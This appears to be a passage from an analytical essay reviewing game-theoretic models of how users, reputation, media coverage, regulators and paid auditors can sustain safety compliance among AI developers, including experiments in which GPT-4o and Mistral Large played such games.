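Trusters check good developers less than half as often as tit-for-tat users do, yet the market has more good developers with trusters in it. Trusters' share of users stays at 11%, because a developer that cuts corners loses a truster after one round, just as it loses a tit-for-tat user. But trusters spend so little on checking good developers that checking stays worthwhile until good developers are more common.

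When all three types are present, the one that can sustain the highest compliance displaces the other two. That type is trust when a check lowers the payoff by 0.1 and, by a narrow margin, distrust when a check lowers it by 0.5. A strategy's average growth over a cycle equals its growth at average compliance, so a type that does worse at the balanced mixture dies out however wide the swings are.

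These averages would flatter trust in a market that also contained exploiters.

### The oscillating simulations

Bashir and colleagues ran the replicator equation with all five user strategies and a fine of 0.1, and compared three costs of checking. The strategies started with equal shares, so half of developers complied at first.

When checks cost almost nothing, developers quickly converged on full compliance. Bashir and colleagues report that distrustful users became the most common type, but under their payoff table, trusters earn at least as much as distrustful users whenever at least half of developers comply. Full compliance cannot last if checks cost anything, because users slowly stop checking. But the decline may take longer than a simulation runs, and at a cost of 0.01, compliance would still average over 99%.

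At a cost of 0.5, compliance repeatedly rose close to 100%, fell towards zero and recovered. Users who always adopted were the largest group most of the time, but more watchful users, especially distrustful ones, periodically overtook them. This cycle is the loop around 49% compliance in the table above.

At a cost of 1, users first moved to always adopting, developers then cut corners, and users left for good. Distrust is the only checking strategy that can beat always adopting at this cost, and it is the best choice only when between 16% and 20% of developers comply. When compliance starts at 50%, it falls through this range before enough users have begun to check, and below 16% staying away is the best choice. If the market instead started with close to 20% compliance and about 11% of users distrustful, it could cycle around those levels.

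Bashir and colleagues instead link the oscillations to the saddle point of the game without monitoring, but this explanation cannot be right. At that point, the share of users who adopt is c/v, the compliance cost divided by the fine. With a compliance cost of 0.5 and a fine of 0.1, that share would be 500%.

Bashir and colleagues leave the rest points that produce the cycles out of their results. They find 17 candidates and reject the three at which users who always adopt coexist with one type of checker, because they calculate that some of the shares would fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. For tit-for-tat and distrust, that is true only if unsafe systems still help users. When unsafe systems do harm, their formulas give the 31% and 49% in the table. For trust, they reject the point because its formula gives a negative share of trusters. That formula contains an error. The shares of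 all users must add up to 100%, and 89% always adopt at this point, which leaves 11% who trust. The revised version of the paper contains the same errors.

This correction matters for policy because a market with harmful products and a fine below the cost of compliance need not end up abandoned, as it would if the three stable states that Bashir and colleagues list were the only possible outcomes. Checking adds no stable state in which all users behave alike, but it adds a mixture that the market can circle indefinitely. When a check costs 0.5, on average most users adopt and about half of developers comply. Lowering the cost of a check would raise average compliance, even if the government could not raise the fine.

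Real markets are unlikely to trace a perfect loop. If some users and developers switch strategies at random, the swings gradually shrink and the market settles near the balanced mixture. Late information makes the swings grow instead. If users respond to compliance as it stood a hundredth of a loop earlier, small swings grow by about a fifth with each loop. A freight company that learns about bad forms from a customs penalty three years later may start checking just as developers improve.

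## Reputation: acting on what others have found out

A freight company can learn from other companies' customs penalties instead of waiting for its own. A developer's *reputation* is a record of its past conduct that users can consult without having dealt with the developer. It may consist of ratings, press reports or talk at a trade fair. The record can be wrong, so a developer may have a better or worse reputation than it deserves.

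Users who rely on direct experience must each suffer a loss to learn that a developer is careless. The checking users in the model by Bashir and colleagues each leave a careless developer after one bad round, so a developer with a hundred potential customers can still make a hundred bad sales. If the first customer warns the rest, the developer makes only one bad sale. Reputation also protects people who will buy only once and so can't deter a developer by threatening to leave.

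A regulator usually applies a written standard and can refuse approval, whereas the people who create a reputation may share no standard and cannot stop anyone from selling. A developer can therefore hold every licence it needs and still have a terrible reputation.

### Labels in a market of strangers

Masuda and Nakamura (2012), in *Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game*, worked out when a public record keeps sellers honest in an online market where the same buyer and seller almost never meet twice. The buyer first decides whether to pay in advance. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she pays and the seller ships the goods, both gain h, a number between 0 and 1. If he keeps the money without shipping, he gains 1 and she loses 1. When h is close to 1, honest selling is almost as profitable as cheating.

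Each seller has a public label, good or bad. Sellers either always ship or always cheat, and there are four types of buyer:

- those who buy from everyone
- *readers*, who buy only from sellers with a good label
- contrarians, who buy only from sellers with a bad label
- those who never buy

After a sale, the buyer gives the seller a new label, which replaces the old one, and all other buyers can see it immediately. *Honest raters* give a good label for shipping and a bad one for cheating. *Indifferent raters* give a good label either way. If nobody buys, the label stays the same. Masuda and Nakamura also allow for mistakes. In their main numerical example, buyers do the opposite of what they intended 10% of the time, and 2% of labels are reversed.

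Suppose that all buyers are readers and honest raters. An honest seller with a good label makes a sale in 90% of meetings and wrongly gets a bad label in 2% of those sales, so it loses its good label in 1.8% of meetings. With a bad label, it sells only in the 10% of meetings where a buyer makes a mistake, and it regains its good label in 9.8% of meetings. In the long run, it has a good label 84% of the time (9.8/(9.8 + 1.8)) and sells in 78% of meetings. A cheat nearly always has a bad label and sells in 10% of meetings. Honest selling is therefore more profitable when 0.78h is greater than 0.10, or when h is above about 0.13.

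Indifferent raters help cheats to keep their good labels. At the same error rates, Masuda and Nakamura's condition for stable cooperation becomes

share of honest raters > 0.151 × (1/h − 1)

This is 60% when h is 0.2, 15% when h is 0.5 and 3.8% when h is 0.8. An AI developer is in a slightly worse position than these sellers because it pays for safety before it sells anything. With the default benefit of 4, a compliance cost of 0.5 and no fine, complying is more profitable once about 3% of users rate honestly, provided all users read the ratings.

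Not all of them will. If every buyer reads labels and h is 0.8, honest sellers earn about six times as much as cheats, and cheats die out. A bad label then marks only honest sellers who were unlucky, so buyers who ignore labels get extra good deals. They spread until cheating pays as well as honesty. The outcome depends on how many buyers rate honestly:

| Buyers who rate honestly | Buyers who read labels | Sellers who ship |
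|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 98% |
| 50% | 39% | 96% |
| 10% | 82% | 85% |
| Below 3.8% | None, since nobody buys | None |

Reading is free in this model, so cost doesn't limit the number of readers. At equilibrium, buying from a seller with a bad label breaks even on average. The number of honest sellers per cheat equals a cheat's chance of getting a bad label after a sale divided by an honest seller's chance. If all raters are honest, these chances are 98% and 2%, so there are 49 honest sellers for each cheat.

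The market settles at this mixture, unlike markets in the inspection game, which kept circling theirs. When more buyers ignore labels, honest sellers with undeserved bad labels make sales sooner and clear their names. The sellers who still have bad labels are then more likely to be cheats, which makes reading labels worthwhile again. Masuda and Nakamura prove that the mixture is stable whenever it exists. But the state in which nobody buys and every seller cheats is always stable too, so a market must start with enough honest sellers and willing buyers to reach the mixture.

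Masuda and Nakamura hold the share of honest raters fixed, which they acknowledge is a weakness. Rating takes time and benefits only later buyers, so honest raters may stop rating. They suggest paying people to rate, or denying people who never contribute access to the ratings.

### How many users have to hear

News about a seller may reach only some buyers. *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) studies this case with a version of Berg's game. An investor either keeps one unit of money or gives it to a trustee, and money given is tripled. Sometimes the investor knows in advance what fraction of the tripled sum the trustee will return.

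A trustee who returns just over a third leaves the investor slightly better off and keeps about 2. One who returns nothing keeps 3, but only when the investor doesn't know that he returns nothing. If investors know this half of the time and otherwise trust him, he averages 1.5, less than if he had returned a third. If they know a fifth of the time, he averages 2.4, which is more. Returning nothing therefore earns him more only when investors know less than a third of the time or, in general, less than one divided by the multiplier.

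Rauwolf and Bryson (2018) repeated the simulation in *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, using 500 investors, 500 trustees and a slightly different rule for choosing among trustees. With one trustee available at a time, trust began to fail when investors knew about the trustee in fewer than about 30% of cases, close to the calculated threshold of one third.

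The same reasoning applies to developers. If informed users avoid careless developers and everyone else adopts, complying is more profitable when the share of informed users is above

(c − v) / (b_c − v)

With a fine of 0.1, the required share of informed users is 10.3%. This is slightly below the 11.4% needed when users check for themselves, because informed users never make the first bad purchase. If compliance cost 2 instead of 0.5, about half of users would have to be informed.

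Buyers may get little from sellers even when they are well informed about them. In Rauwolf and Bryson's simulation, a trustee with no competitors returned barely more than the one-third share that made investing worthwhile. Manapat and colleagues found that competition among trustees can push the returned share much higher. This suggests that reputation can lead an AI monopolist to make its system just good enough to use, but that greater safety requires competitors.

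Manapat's summary *The Evolution of Trust* (ProSocial World, 2013) reports that a population settles into trust and trustworthiness when investors have information about trustees often enough. In an intermediate range, it cycles between trust and distrust. Trustworthiness rises before trust does, so a lag between safer products and wider use doesn't by itself show that reputation has failed.

News can also be old or contradictory. Manapat and Rand (2012), in *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust*, let investors act on outdated information and remember conflicting reports. Trust survived both with moderate levels of information. This is consistent with the earlier finding that delays make cycles of checking grow, because that finding concerns news about the whole market, which leads users to check at the wrong time when it is old. News about one developer stays useful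 for longer if that developer seldom changes.

With the default payoffs, reputation can deter a developer from cutting corners even if users are slow to find out. When the fine is 0.1, a developer that cuts corners earns an extra 0.4 per round until users hear of it, then loses 3.5 per round for as long as its bad reputation lasts. One year of bad reputation therefore outweighs more than eight years of undetected savings, if the developer cares as much about later profits as about present ones. A start-up that expects to be sold soon may care less about later profits.

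### Paying to ask

Finding out about a stranger usually takes time or effort. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) studies when it is worthwhile. In the paper's game, player 1 can refuse to deal, which gives both players a modest payoff, or trust player 2. If player 2 cooperates, both earn more. If he defects, he earns 1 and she gets nothing. Each player 2 has his own probability of cooperating, and player 1 can give up some of her payoff to see a sample of his past decisions.

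If all partners are alike, asking is a waste of money, because the answer wouldn't change what she does. This holds whether they are all reliable or all unreliable. For a sample of one decision, the payoffs imply that asking can be the best choice only if

variance of partners' probability of cooperating > cost of asking / payoff from a successful deal

In one of McNamara and colleagues' examples, asking about a partner lowers the payoff by 0.005 and a successful deal raises it by 0.6. For asking to be worthwhile, the variance in partners' probabilities of cooperating has to exceed 0.0083, a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. This threshold applies only when the average partner cooperates half of the time, so that trusting everyone and trusting nobody give the same payoff. Further from that average, partners have to differ more. If asking lowered the payoff by 0.05 instead,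 the spread would have to be as wide as if every probability from 0 to 1 were equally common.

In the simulations, random variation among partners came from mutation. When mutation was rare, nobody gained by asking about partners, and the most common type of partner never cooperated. When a tenth of offspring moved to each neighbouring level of trustworthiness, asking became worthwhile and partners became more trustworthy. In a real market, unpredictable firms could have the same effect if they kept arriving, because buyers would have a reason to keep asking.

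Variation can also sustain itself. When players could see two past decisions, one stable outcome contained both partners who never cooperated and partners who cooperated fairly often. Those who never cooperated exploited players who trusted everyone, while the others cooperated often enough to satisfy most players who asked about their past decisions. The differences between partners made it worthwhile to keep asking, and the mix of players who asked and players who trusted everyone allowed both types of partner to persist. When players could see three or four decisions, such mixtures became more common, but so did markets that never settled.

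### Users who pay for journalism

In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. A post about it spread, newspapers reported it, and Google adjusted the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this episode to introduce a model in which bad publicity is the only penalty.

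Users in the model can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two news outlets. The good outlet, funded by its readers, investigates developers and judges them correctly with probability q. The bad outlet is free and judges them by coin toss. Developers comply or cut corners, and users lose twice as much from an unsafe system as they gain from a safe one.

The good outlet sends a fraction q of its readers to a compliant developer and 1 − q to a careless one. Everyone else adopts or stays away regardless of what the developer did. Complying is therefore more profitable when

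share of users who follow the good outlet > c / ((2q − 1)b_c)

With 90% accuracy, the share is 31% if compliance costs a quarter of the developer's revenue and 62.5% if it costs half. Readers of the bad outlet don't count toward this share, however many there are.

Errors in the outlet's verdicts weaken the developer's incentive to comply and make the outlet less useful to its readers. Suppose a safe system is worth 0.4 to users, an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and following the good outlet costs 0.1. Under the model's payoffs, paying for news can be a user's best choice only if more than 69% of the verdicts are correct. At 90% accuracy, it can be the best choice only at prices up to about 0.21. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report cooperation at prices up to about 0.35, perhaps because their runs ended before all the readers had stopped paying for news.

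Below these limits, the market cycles much as it did with tit-for-tat users. Users who read the good outlet make compliance profitable. Once developers comply, users who adopt blindly do better because they don't pay for the news, and careless developers then return to exploit them. When the news costs 0.05, readers and blind adopters do equally well if 88% of developers comply.

Whether a market reaches this cycle depends on where it starts. In one pair of runs, with users divided equally among the four strategies, a market that began with 50% compliance kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed into unsafe systems that nobody used. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting points at a lower compliance cost, and 38.6% of them led to collapse. In simulations of 100 users and 50 developers, the market could escape collapse because a few users and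 developers kept trying other strategies at random.

### Commentators who pay for themselves

A newspaper or an independent reviewer may pay for an investigation out of its own pocket, hoping to gain standing with the public. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, make such commentators players in their own right, alongside users, developers and regulators. A commentator who investigates always gets the answer right. One who doesn't investigate makes a guess, which is wrong with some fixed probability. Commentators gain reputation from correct recommendations and lose it from wrong ones, but only when users follow them. Investigating is more profitable when

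share of users who follow × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose the reward is 5, the penalty is 1 and half of guesses are wrong. If an investigation costs 0.5, commentators investigate once more than a sixth of users follow them, but if it costs 5, they never investigate.

This condition would be harder to meet in a market that is already fairly safe. If 95% of developers complied, a commentator could call every product safe without investigating and be wrong only 5% of the time. The left-hand side would then be at most 0.3, which is less than even the lower investigation cost. Balabanova and colleagues hold the chance of a wrong guess fixed, so guessing doesn't become more accurate in their model as compliance rises. McNamara and colleagues found the same difficulty, that inquiry stops being worthwhile when there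 is little left to discover.

When half of guesses are wrong and there is no fine, compliance is profitable for developers if the share of commentators who investigate, multiplied by the share of users who follow them, exceeds c/b_c, which is one-eighth at the default values. If half of users follow, more than a quarter of commentators have to investigate.

When Balabanova and colleagues assumed that commentators always report the facts about developers, users followed the commentators and developers complied, while regulators stopped spending money on enforcement. When commentators could choose whether to report the facts, low rewards and low penalties made factual reporting collapse and unsafe development increase. When rewards were high enough, investigation by commentators, adoption by users and compliance by developers were stable together, even without regulators.

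That result is more hopeful than the cycles in the other media model, partly because users have fewer options. They can follow a commentator or never adopt, so nobody can adopt blindly and benefit from other people's attention. In most of the simulations, even unsafe systems were slightly useful. If unsafe systems harm users, the payoffs make a second state stable, in which nobody investigates, nobody adopts and systems are unsafe, whatever the reward for good reporting.

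Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, with either GPT-4o or Mistral Large playing all of them. Each player saw the payoffs for all 16 outcomes and chose once between two neutrally named options, without communicating with the others. Commentators investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough. With no reward, a larger penalty for errors made them investigate more. Developers under investigation mostly complied, regulators did not enforce, and users always adopted, as expected when even an unsafe system has some value. GPT-4o investigated more readily than Mistral Large.

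The models' choices largely agree with the equations, but they are weak evidence about how journalists or companies behave. Each model was instructed to maximise its reward and given the numbers needed to do so. An editor has to guess what a scoop will be worth, and may publish it even if the expected reward is low.

### When coverage can replace a fine

At the default payoffs and with 90% accuracy, compliance is profitable without any fine if 16% of users follow a good outlet and the rest adopt blindly. That share may be achievable for a widely used product. With a fine of 0.3, which is still below the cost of compliance, 7% would be enough.

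However, coverage cannot keep every developer compliant permanently. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' analysis, the state in which all developers comply and all users adopt blindly is stable only if complying costs less than cutting corners. A fine larger than the cost of compliance keeps that state stable even if no users read the coverage. Coverage can therefore replace a fine where fairly high compliance is acceptable and occasional relapses do limited damage.

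Reputation also works only when users are the ones harmed and are free to leave. A freight company has a reason to drop an agent that leaks the company's data, but less reason to drop one that saves it money by copying other people's work, even if it has read reports of the copying. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave harms to third parties out of their model. A fine can cover these harms because it doesn't depend on users' wish to protect themselves.

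### A failure, a bought review and a blank record

Suppose a customs agent has filed five million forms, and one disastrous mistake has made the news. In Masuda and Nakamura's market, that mistake would hardly matter. A seller's label reflects only the latest rating, so an honest seller recovers after about ten meetings, even if every buyer reads labels. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) instead uses a graded score, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each good act and towards 0 after each bad one. If the fraction is a tenth, one failure lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and 22 good acts bring it back above 0.99.

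Newspapers don't report safe uses, so a real record may contain only failures. How users should interpret it depends on what share of failures becomes public. Suppose a careful developer's agent fails once in ten million uses and a careless developer's once in ten thousand. Over five million uses, the careless developer would have about 500 failures. If all failures become public, a record with just one practically proves that the developer is careful. If only one in 500 does, the careless developer is several hundred times as likely as the careful one to have that record. A count of scandals is therefore hard to interpret without good incident reporting.

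**Purchased reviews.** A developer who buys reviews has a false reputation, but it still counts as a reputation under the definition used here because users can read the record and act on it. In Masuda and Nakamura's model, a bought review works like a label from an indifferent rater. If every buyer reads labels, honest selling can survive with up to 96% of raters indifferent when h is 0.8, but only up to 40% when h is 0.2.

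Fake reviews can do more harm in practice than in the model, which allows only one rating per sale. A developer that can buy reviews without selling anything can replace a bad label the day it appears. When the fine is 0.1, cutting corners saves 0.4 per user per round, so it remains more profitable than complying as long as the fake reviews cost less than this saving. Rivals can also post false complaints. If these put bad labels on a fifth of honest sales, the ratio of honest sellers to cheats falls from 49:1 to about 5:1, even when all genuine buyers rate honestly.

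A new developer with no record has neither a good nor a bad reputation, but a market with only two labels has to give it one of them. Masuda and Nakamura show that the starting label makes no difference in the long run, though it can matter a great deal at first. If newcomers start with a bad label and all buyers are readers, an honest newcomer waits about ten meetings for its first sale. If 77% of buyers ignore labels, as in the top row of the table, it waits between one and two. Buyers who ignore labels seem to free-ride on other people's vigilance, but they also make it easier for new firms to enter the market.

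If newcomers start with a good label, a careless developer can abandon its name after each bad rating and return under a new one. With a fine of 0.1, it earns 3.9 from a sale under each new name, while a compliant developer would earn 3.5 from the same sale. Reputation then deters the careless developer only if a new name costs more than 0.4.

Users could instead judge newcomers as a group, but newcomers may comply much less often than the market as a whole. Suppose that 90 of 100 developers comply, five new compliant developers enter each year, and the ten non-compliant ones each change their names ten times a year. Fewer than 5% of the new names then belong to compliant developers. That is well below the one-sixth needed to make adopting an unknown system worthwhile, so a compliant newcomer needs evidence other than a track record, such as an inspection by someone users already believe.

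## Regulators whom users must also trust

A compliant newcomer gains from an inspection only if the inspector actually checks the system. In the models so far, the developer of an unsafe system pays the fine v automatically, and nobody pays to find the violation. In practice, a government agency, a standards body or a private auditor has to find it, and each can save money by not looking. So the freight company has to judge the inspector as well as the developer.

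### Why enforcement never pays

Alalawi and colleagues make regulators a third population, alongside users who adopt or stay away and developers who comply or cut corners. A regulator either enforces the rules or doesn't. It receives funding b_r for each system in use, perhaps from a tax on sales. Enforcing costs it c_r, and punishing a violator costs a further d. In the 2024 preprint, b_r is 4, c_r is 0.5 in the cheaper of two cases, and d is 0.5. When users adopt, the regulator's payoffs are as follows:

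| | Developer complies | Developer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator enforces** | b_r − c_r = 3.5 | b_r − c_r − d = 3 |
| **Regulator doesn't enforce** | b_r = 4 | b_r = 4 |

When users stay away, enforcing still costs 0.5 and brings in nothing. Writing x for the share of users who adopt and α for the share of developers who comply, as before, the regulator's gain from enforcing is

−c_r − x(1 − α)d

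This is negative whatever users and developers do. It doesn't include the fine, because the regulator doesn't keep it. It doesn't include the funding either, because users cannot tell a strict regulator from a lax one, so both receive the same amount.

If a share z of regulators enforce, a developer's gain from complying is

vxz − c

A larger fine lets fewer enforcing regulators deter developers, but it cannot stop regulators from giving up enforcement. Suppose that every user adopts, every developer complies and 99% of regulators enforce. With a fine of 1.5 and a compliance cost of 0.5, developers have a reason to comply for about 10.6 time units, until fewer than a third of regulators enforce. With a fine of 15, they have a reason to comply for about 15.9 time units. In either case, enforcement disappears and then compliance does too. Users end up adopting unsafe systems if they still benefit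 from them, but adopt none if the systems are harmful.

The result depends on there being enough regulators to copy one another, which fits competing audit firms better than a single national agency. An agency that oversaw the whole market would notice if its lax enforcement drove users away. With harmful products, it would earn 3.5 by enforcing and eventually nothing by not enforcing, so a patient agency would enforce. With products that users keep buying even when unsafe, it would still earn more by not enforcing.

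### Paying regulators for catches

As a first remedy, Alalawi and colleagues have the government reward a regulator for each violator it catches. Let w be the reward minus the cost of punishing. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

wx(1 − α) − c_r

If all users adopt, developers and regulators now play an inspection game like the one between developers and users who check. The two shares change as follows:

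dz/dt = z(1 − z)(w(1 − α) − c_r)

dα/dt = α(1 − α)(vz − c)

Enforcement takes the place of users' checks in the familiar cycle. The two sides balance at

z = c/v and α = 1 − c_r/w

The preprint sets c and c_r at 0.5 and v and w at 1.5, so a third of regulators enforce and two-thirds of developers comply. These shares are also the averages over any full cycle. Doubling the fine would halve average enforcement and leave average compliance at two-thirds, just as a higher fine made users check less without changing compliance. Raising w to 5 would raise average compliance to 90%.

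The preprint's equations have the same form as those for users who check, so each starting point has its own closed loop. The preprint incorrectly describes the result as a "stable limit cycle", a loop that draws in nearby paths, so that a market returns to the same swings after a shock. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, prove that a mixed rest point never attracts the market in any game where each group's payoffs depend only on the other group, as they do here. Duong and Han also worked on the 2024 preprint.

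The difference matters because the size of the swings then depends on where the market starts. A market that starts with half of regulators enforcing and half of developers complying swings between 43% and 86% compliance. In a market with a healthier start, where both shares are 90%, compliance first rises to 99.5% and later falls to 7%. Adopters lose money at that point if unsafe systems do the default amount of harm, because they then need at least a sixth of developers to comply to break even. Some will leave, and if enough do, enforcement ends for good, because regulators earn rewards only from systems in use.

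A different payment rule could damp the oscillations. Song and colleagues show that mixed rest points can be attracting when payoffs also depend on what others in the same group do. The government could create this dependence by dividing a fixed budget among the regulators who catch violators, so that regulators earn less per catch as more of them enforce the rules. In the equations above, making w fall as z rises turns the loops into spirals that converge on the rest point.

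The preprint also states that a market in which users adopt, developers comply and nobody enforces is stable if unsafe systems are harmful and the fine exceeds the cost of compliance, c. This is mistaken, because without enforcement no developer pays the fine, so one that cuts corners saves c. The preprint's own formula gives small deviations from this state a growth rate of +c, which means the state is unstable. The mistake is easy to miss in a simulation because the share of violators grows slowly at first. If one developer in a million initially cuts corners, it takes about 28 time units for the share to reach half, and a run that stopped earlier would appear to have settled in safe use.

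Rewards also do little when harmful products have already driven users away. Under the fixation formulas, with 100 members in each population, noisy copying at β = 0.1 and the default harm, such a market spends about 97% of its time in its worst state, with no enforcement, no compliance and no adoption. Alalawi and colleagues likewise find that rewards alone never get users to adopt harmful technology, but that they produce a mixture of safe and unsafe use when even unsafe systems have some value.

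### Users who look at the regulator first

The second remedy gives users information about regulators. A *discerning* user adopts a system only if the regulator responsible for it has a reputation for enforcing. The alternative is never to adopt. A lax regulator now has no users and therefore no funding, so the gain from enforcing is

b_r x + wx(1 − α) − c_r

In a market where every user is discerning and every developer complies, this equals b_r − c_r. The safe state is therefore stable, even without rewards, if the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of compliance.

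The cost of enforcement determines the outcome. Alalawi and colleagues compare costs of 0.5 and 5, with funding of 4 in both cases. At a cost of 0.5, a regulator in the safe market earns 3.5 by enforcing and nothing by being lax. At a cost of 5, it loses 1 by enforcing. Under the fixation formulas, with the default harm and no reward for catches, the model spends more than 99% of the time in safe, regulated use at the lower cost. At the higher cost, it spends about 99% of the time in a state where developers cut corners and nobody uses their systems.

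At the higher cost, a bigger reward for catching violators cannot sustain the safe state, because a safe market has no violators to catch. It can only restart a cycle in which unsafe development keeps returning. Either the funding has to rise above 5 or enforcement has to become cheaper. Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluating the most capable models takes expensive hardware and staff whom developers also want to hire, and they recommend public investment in testing capacity. In the journal version, they also make their conclusion about discerning users conditional on the cost of implementing regulation.

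When unsafe systems are still worth using, users can end up worse off by being discerning. If enforcement is too expensive to last, discerning users reject systems that would have benefited them slightly, and Alalawi and colleagues find that adoption falls.

Moving from lax to strict regulation is easier with discerning users than with rewards. While no regulator enforces, discerning users behave the same way as users who never adopt, so discernment can spread by chance without making users worse off. Once about a seventh of users are discerning, a regulator gains by enforcing even if every developer is careless, because it attracts users whom its rivals cannot. The first discerning users to adopt may be harmed, since a strict regulator can punish a careless developer without making its product safe.

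The model leaves out users who adopt no matter who the regulator is. Suppose that these blind adopters enter the safe market, leaving a share s of discerning users. Enforcement then pays only while

s > c_r / b_r

At the lower cost of enforcement, at least one-eighth of users must be discerning for regulators to keep enforcing. While every regulator enforces, blind adopters earn as much as discerning users. If a few regulators turn lax and developers still comply, blind adopters do better because they don't turn down safe systems. If finding out about regulators also takes effort, users will gradually stop doing it, and once fewer than one-eighth are discerning, regulators stop enforcing too. The remedy therefore moves the free-rider problem from checking developers to checking regulators.

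Trusting a regulator may still be worthwhile, because one regulator covers many developers and its record can spare a user many separate checks. But the record has to be public and specific. Alalawi and colleagues suggest a register of models, so that users can see which evaluation belongs to which system, and they want regulators to register their tests in advance. Academics and the press could help users interpret the results, if they have their own reasons to investigate.

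### Language models play the game

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the same game. In each game, one model played the user, the developer and the regulator as three separate agents that could not communicate. The model was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both long since superseded. The benefits were 4 for every role, the fine was 1.5 and compliance cost 0.5. They varied the cost of enforcement between 0.5 and 5, the reward for catches, and μ between −0.1 and 0.2. Games lasted either one round or ten.

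In single rounds where users could not condition their decision on the regulator, the users played by GPT-4o mostly did not adopt, its developers were divided, and its regulators enforced more often as the reward rose. Allowing conditional adoption made its users more trusting and its developers more compliant, even when enforcement cost 5. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, whose users then did not adopt, developers did not comply, and regulators did not enforce.

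Mistral's response may not be an error. When the enforcement cost is low and users are discerning, a single round has two stable outcomes: safe, regulated use, and no use with no regulation. The payoffs don't determine which one a player should expect from the others. Mistral's behaviour with unconditional adoption is harder to explain. It favoured enforcement, compliance and adoption even at an enforcement cost of 5, when a regulator would earn −1 by enforcing and 4 by doing nothing.

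Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but became less cooperative, while its users' adoption rate stayed low and fairly steady. In Mistral's games, adoption, compliance and enforcement dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as risk aversion for a user or strictness for a regulator, but tested this only with discerning users, cheap enforcement and harmful products. Most of these games ended without adoption, compliance or enforcement, whichever model was playing.

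Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o mixed the payoffs with information about real regulation from its training data. When Balabanova and colleagues gave the same two models a game with commentators, their choices mostly matched the equations. In Buscemi and colleagues' game, however, changing the language model could reverse the effect of conditional trust. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how human regulators behave or how the much stronger models of 2026 would play.

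### Auditors whom companies can size up

A government could license private auditors and require every AI company to hire one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed such *regulatory markets* in 2019, hoping that competition would produce better ways to test AI systems. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay the auditors.

In their model, 50 companies race to market and can go faster by skipping safety work. An auditor can be thorough or lax. Being thorough lowers its payoff by 1 and, in the main example, gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A lax auditor catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they choose a strategy. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a thorough auditor.

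A *bounty* pays the auditor for each unsafe company it catches. A *vigilant* payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back on discovering that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
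| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A thorough auditor's clients are all safe, so it bears the cost of good tests and never collects a bounty. A larger bounty would make thoroughness profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but those companies would soon learn to be safe under thorough auditors. In the simulations, auditors became lax and companies acted as if there were no auditors. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence, because a thorough auditor keeps the payment when its clients are safe, while a lax one loses it when its clients are unsafe. If lax auditors catch no unsafe companies, any payment above the extra cost of thoroughness is enough. If they caught unsafe companies half the time, the payment would have to be a third larger.

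Alalawi and colleagues' model also rewards regulators with a bounty for catching violators, but there the bounty keeps a third of regulators enforcing on average. This is because developers respond to the average strictness of all regulators, so a strict regulator always meets some violators. If each developer could see how strict its own regulator was, it would comply under a strict one and cut corners under a lax one, and enforcement would collapse as it does in *Both eyes open*.

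The advantage of the vigilant payment also depends on developers being able to tell regulators apart. If they cannot, and enforcement always exposes violators, a bounty of g adds g(1 − α) to the gain from enforcing. A vigilant payment of g adds the same amount, because a strict regulator always keeps g while a lax one keeps it only if its developer complied, which happens with probability α. The two payments therefore have the same effect on enforcement, but the vigilant one costs the government more. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors probably learn how thorough those auditors are, so I find the warning against bounties persuasive for private auditing.

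Vigilant payments don't fully remove the problem. Under thorough auditors, companies that are always safe earn the same as companies that are safe only when watched, so the market can drift towards companies that are always safe. A lax auditor then earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2 (top row of the table), so auditors become lax and unsafe companies can return.

The government must also be able to discover what the auditors missed. Users therefore have to trust the competence of another inspector, though the government may need to examine only a sample of cases. Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant payments require a capable public monitor, and they present regulatory markets as a complement to government oversight.

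Their argument also applies to reputation. If users think highly of regulators that expose many violations, reputation works like a bounty, and a regulator whose developers all comply looks idle. A discerning user needs to know how likely the regulator would be to detect a violation if one occurred, which the number of violations it has caught doesn't show. Bova and colleagues add that auditors paid for each violation they catch may exaggerate or invent violations.

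More enforcement is not always better in this model. When the risk of disaster is low and skipping safety work makes development much faster, society gains from speed, and thorough auditors slow companies down needlessly. A government regulator with the same detection rate deters all the unsafe conduct that society would want to prevent, but it also punishes risks that society would accept. Private auditors on vigilant payments deter less of that conduct and punish fewer acceptable risks, because they stop investing in tests when they cannot deter their clients. Punishing fewer acceptable risks is less of an advantage if AI seriously harms people outside the companies, since society then loses less by erring towards caution.

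### A regulator that suffers from its own inaction

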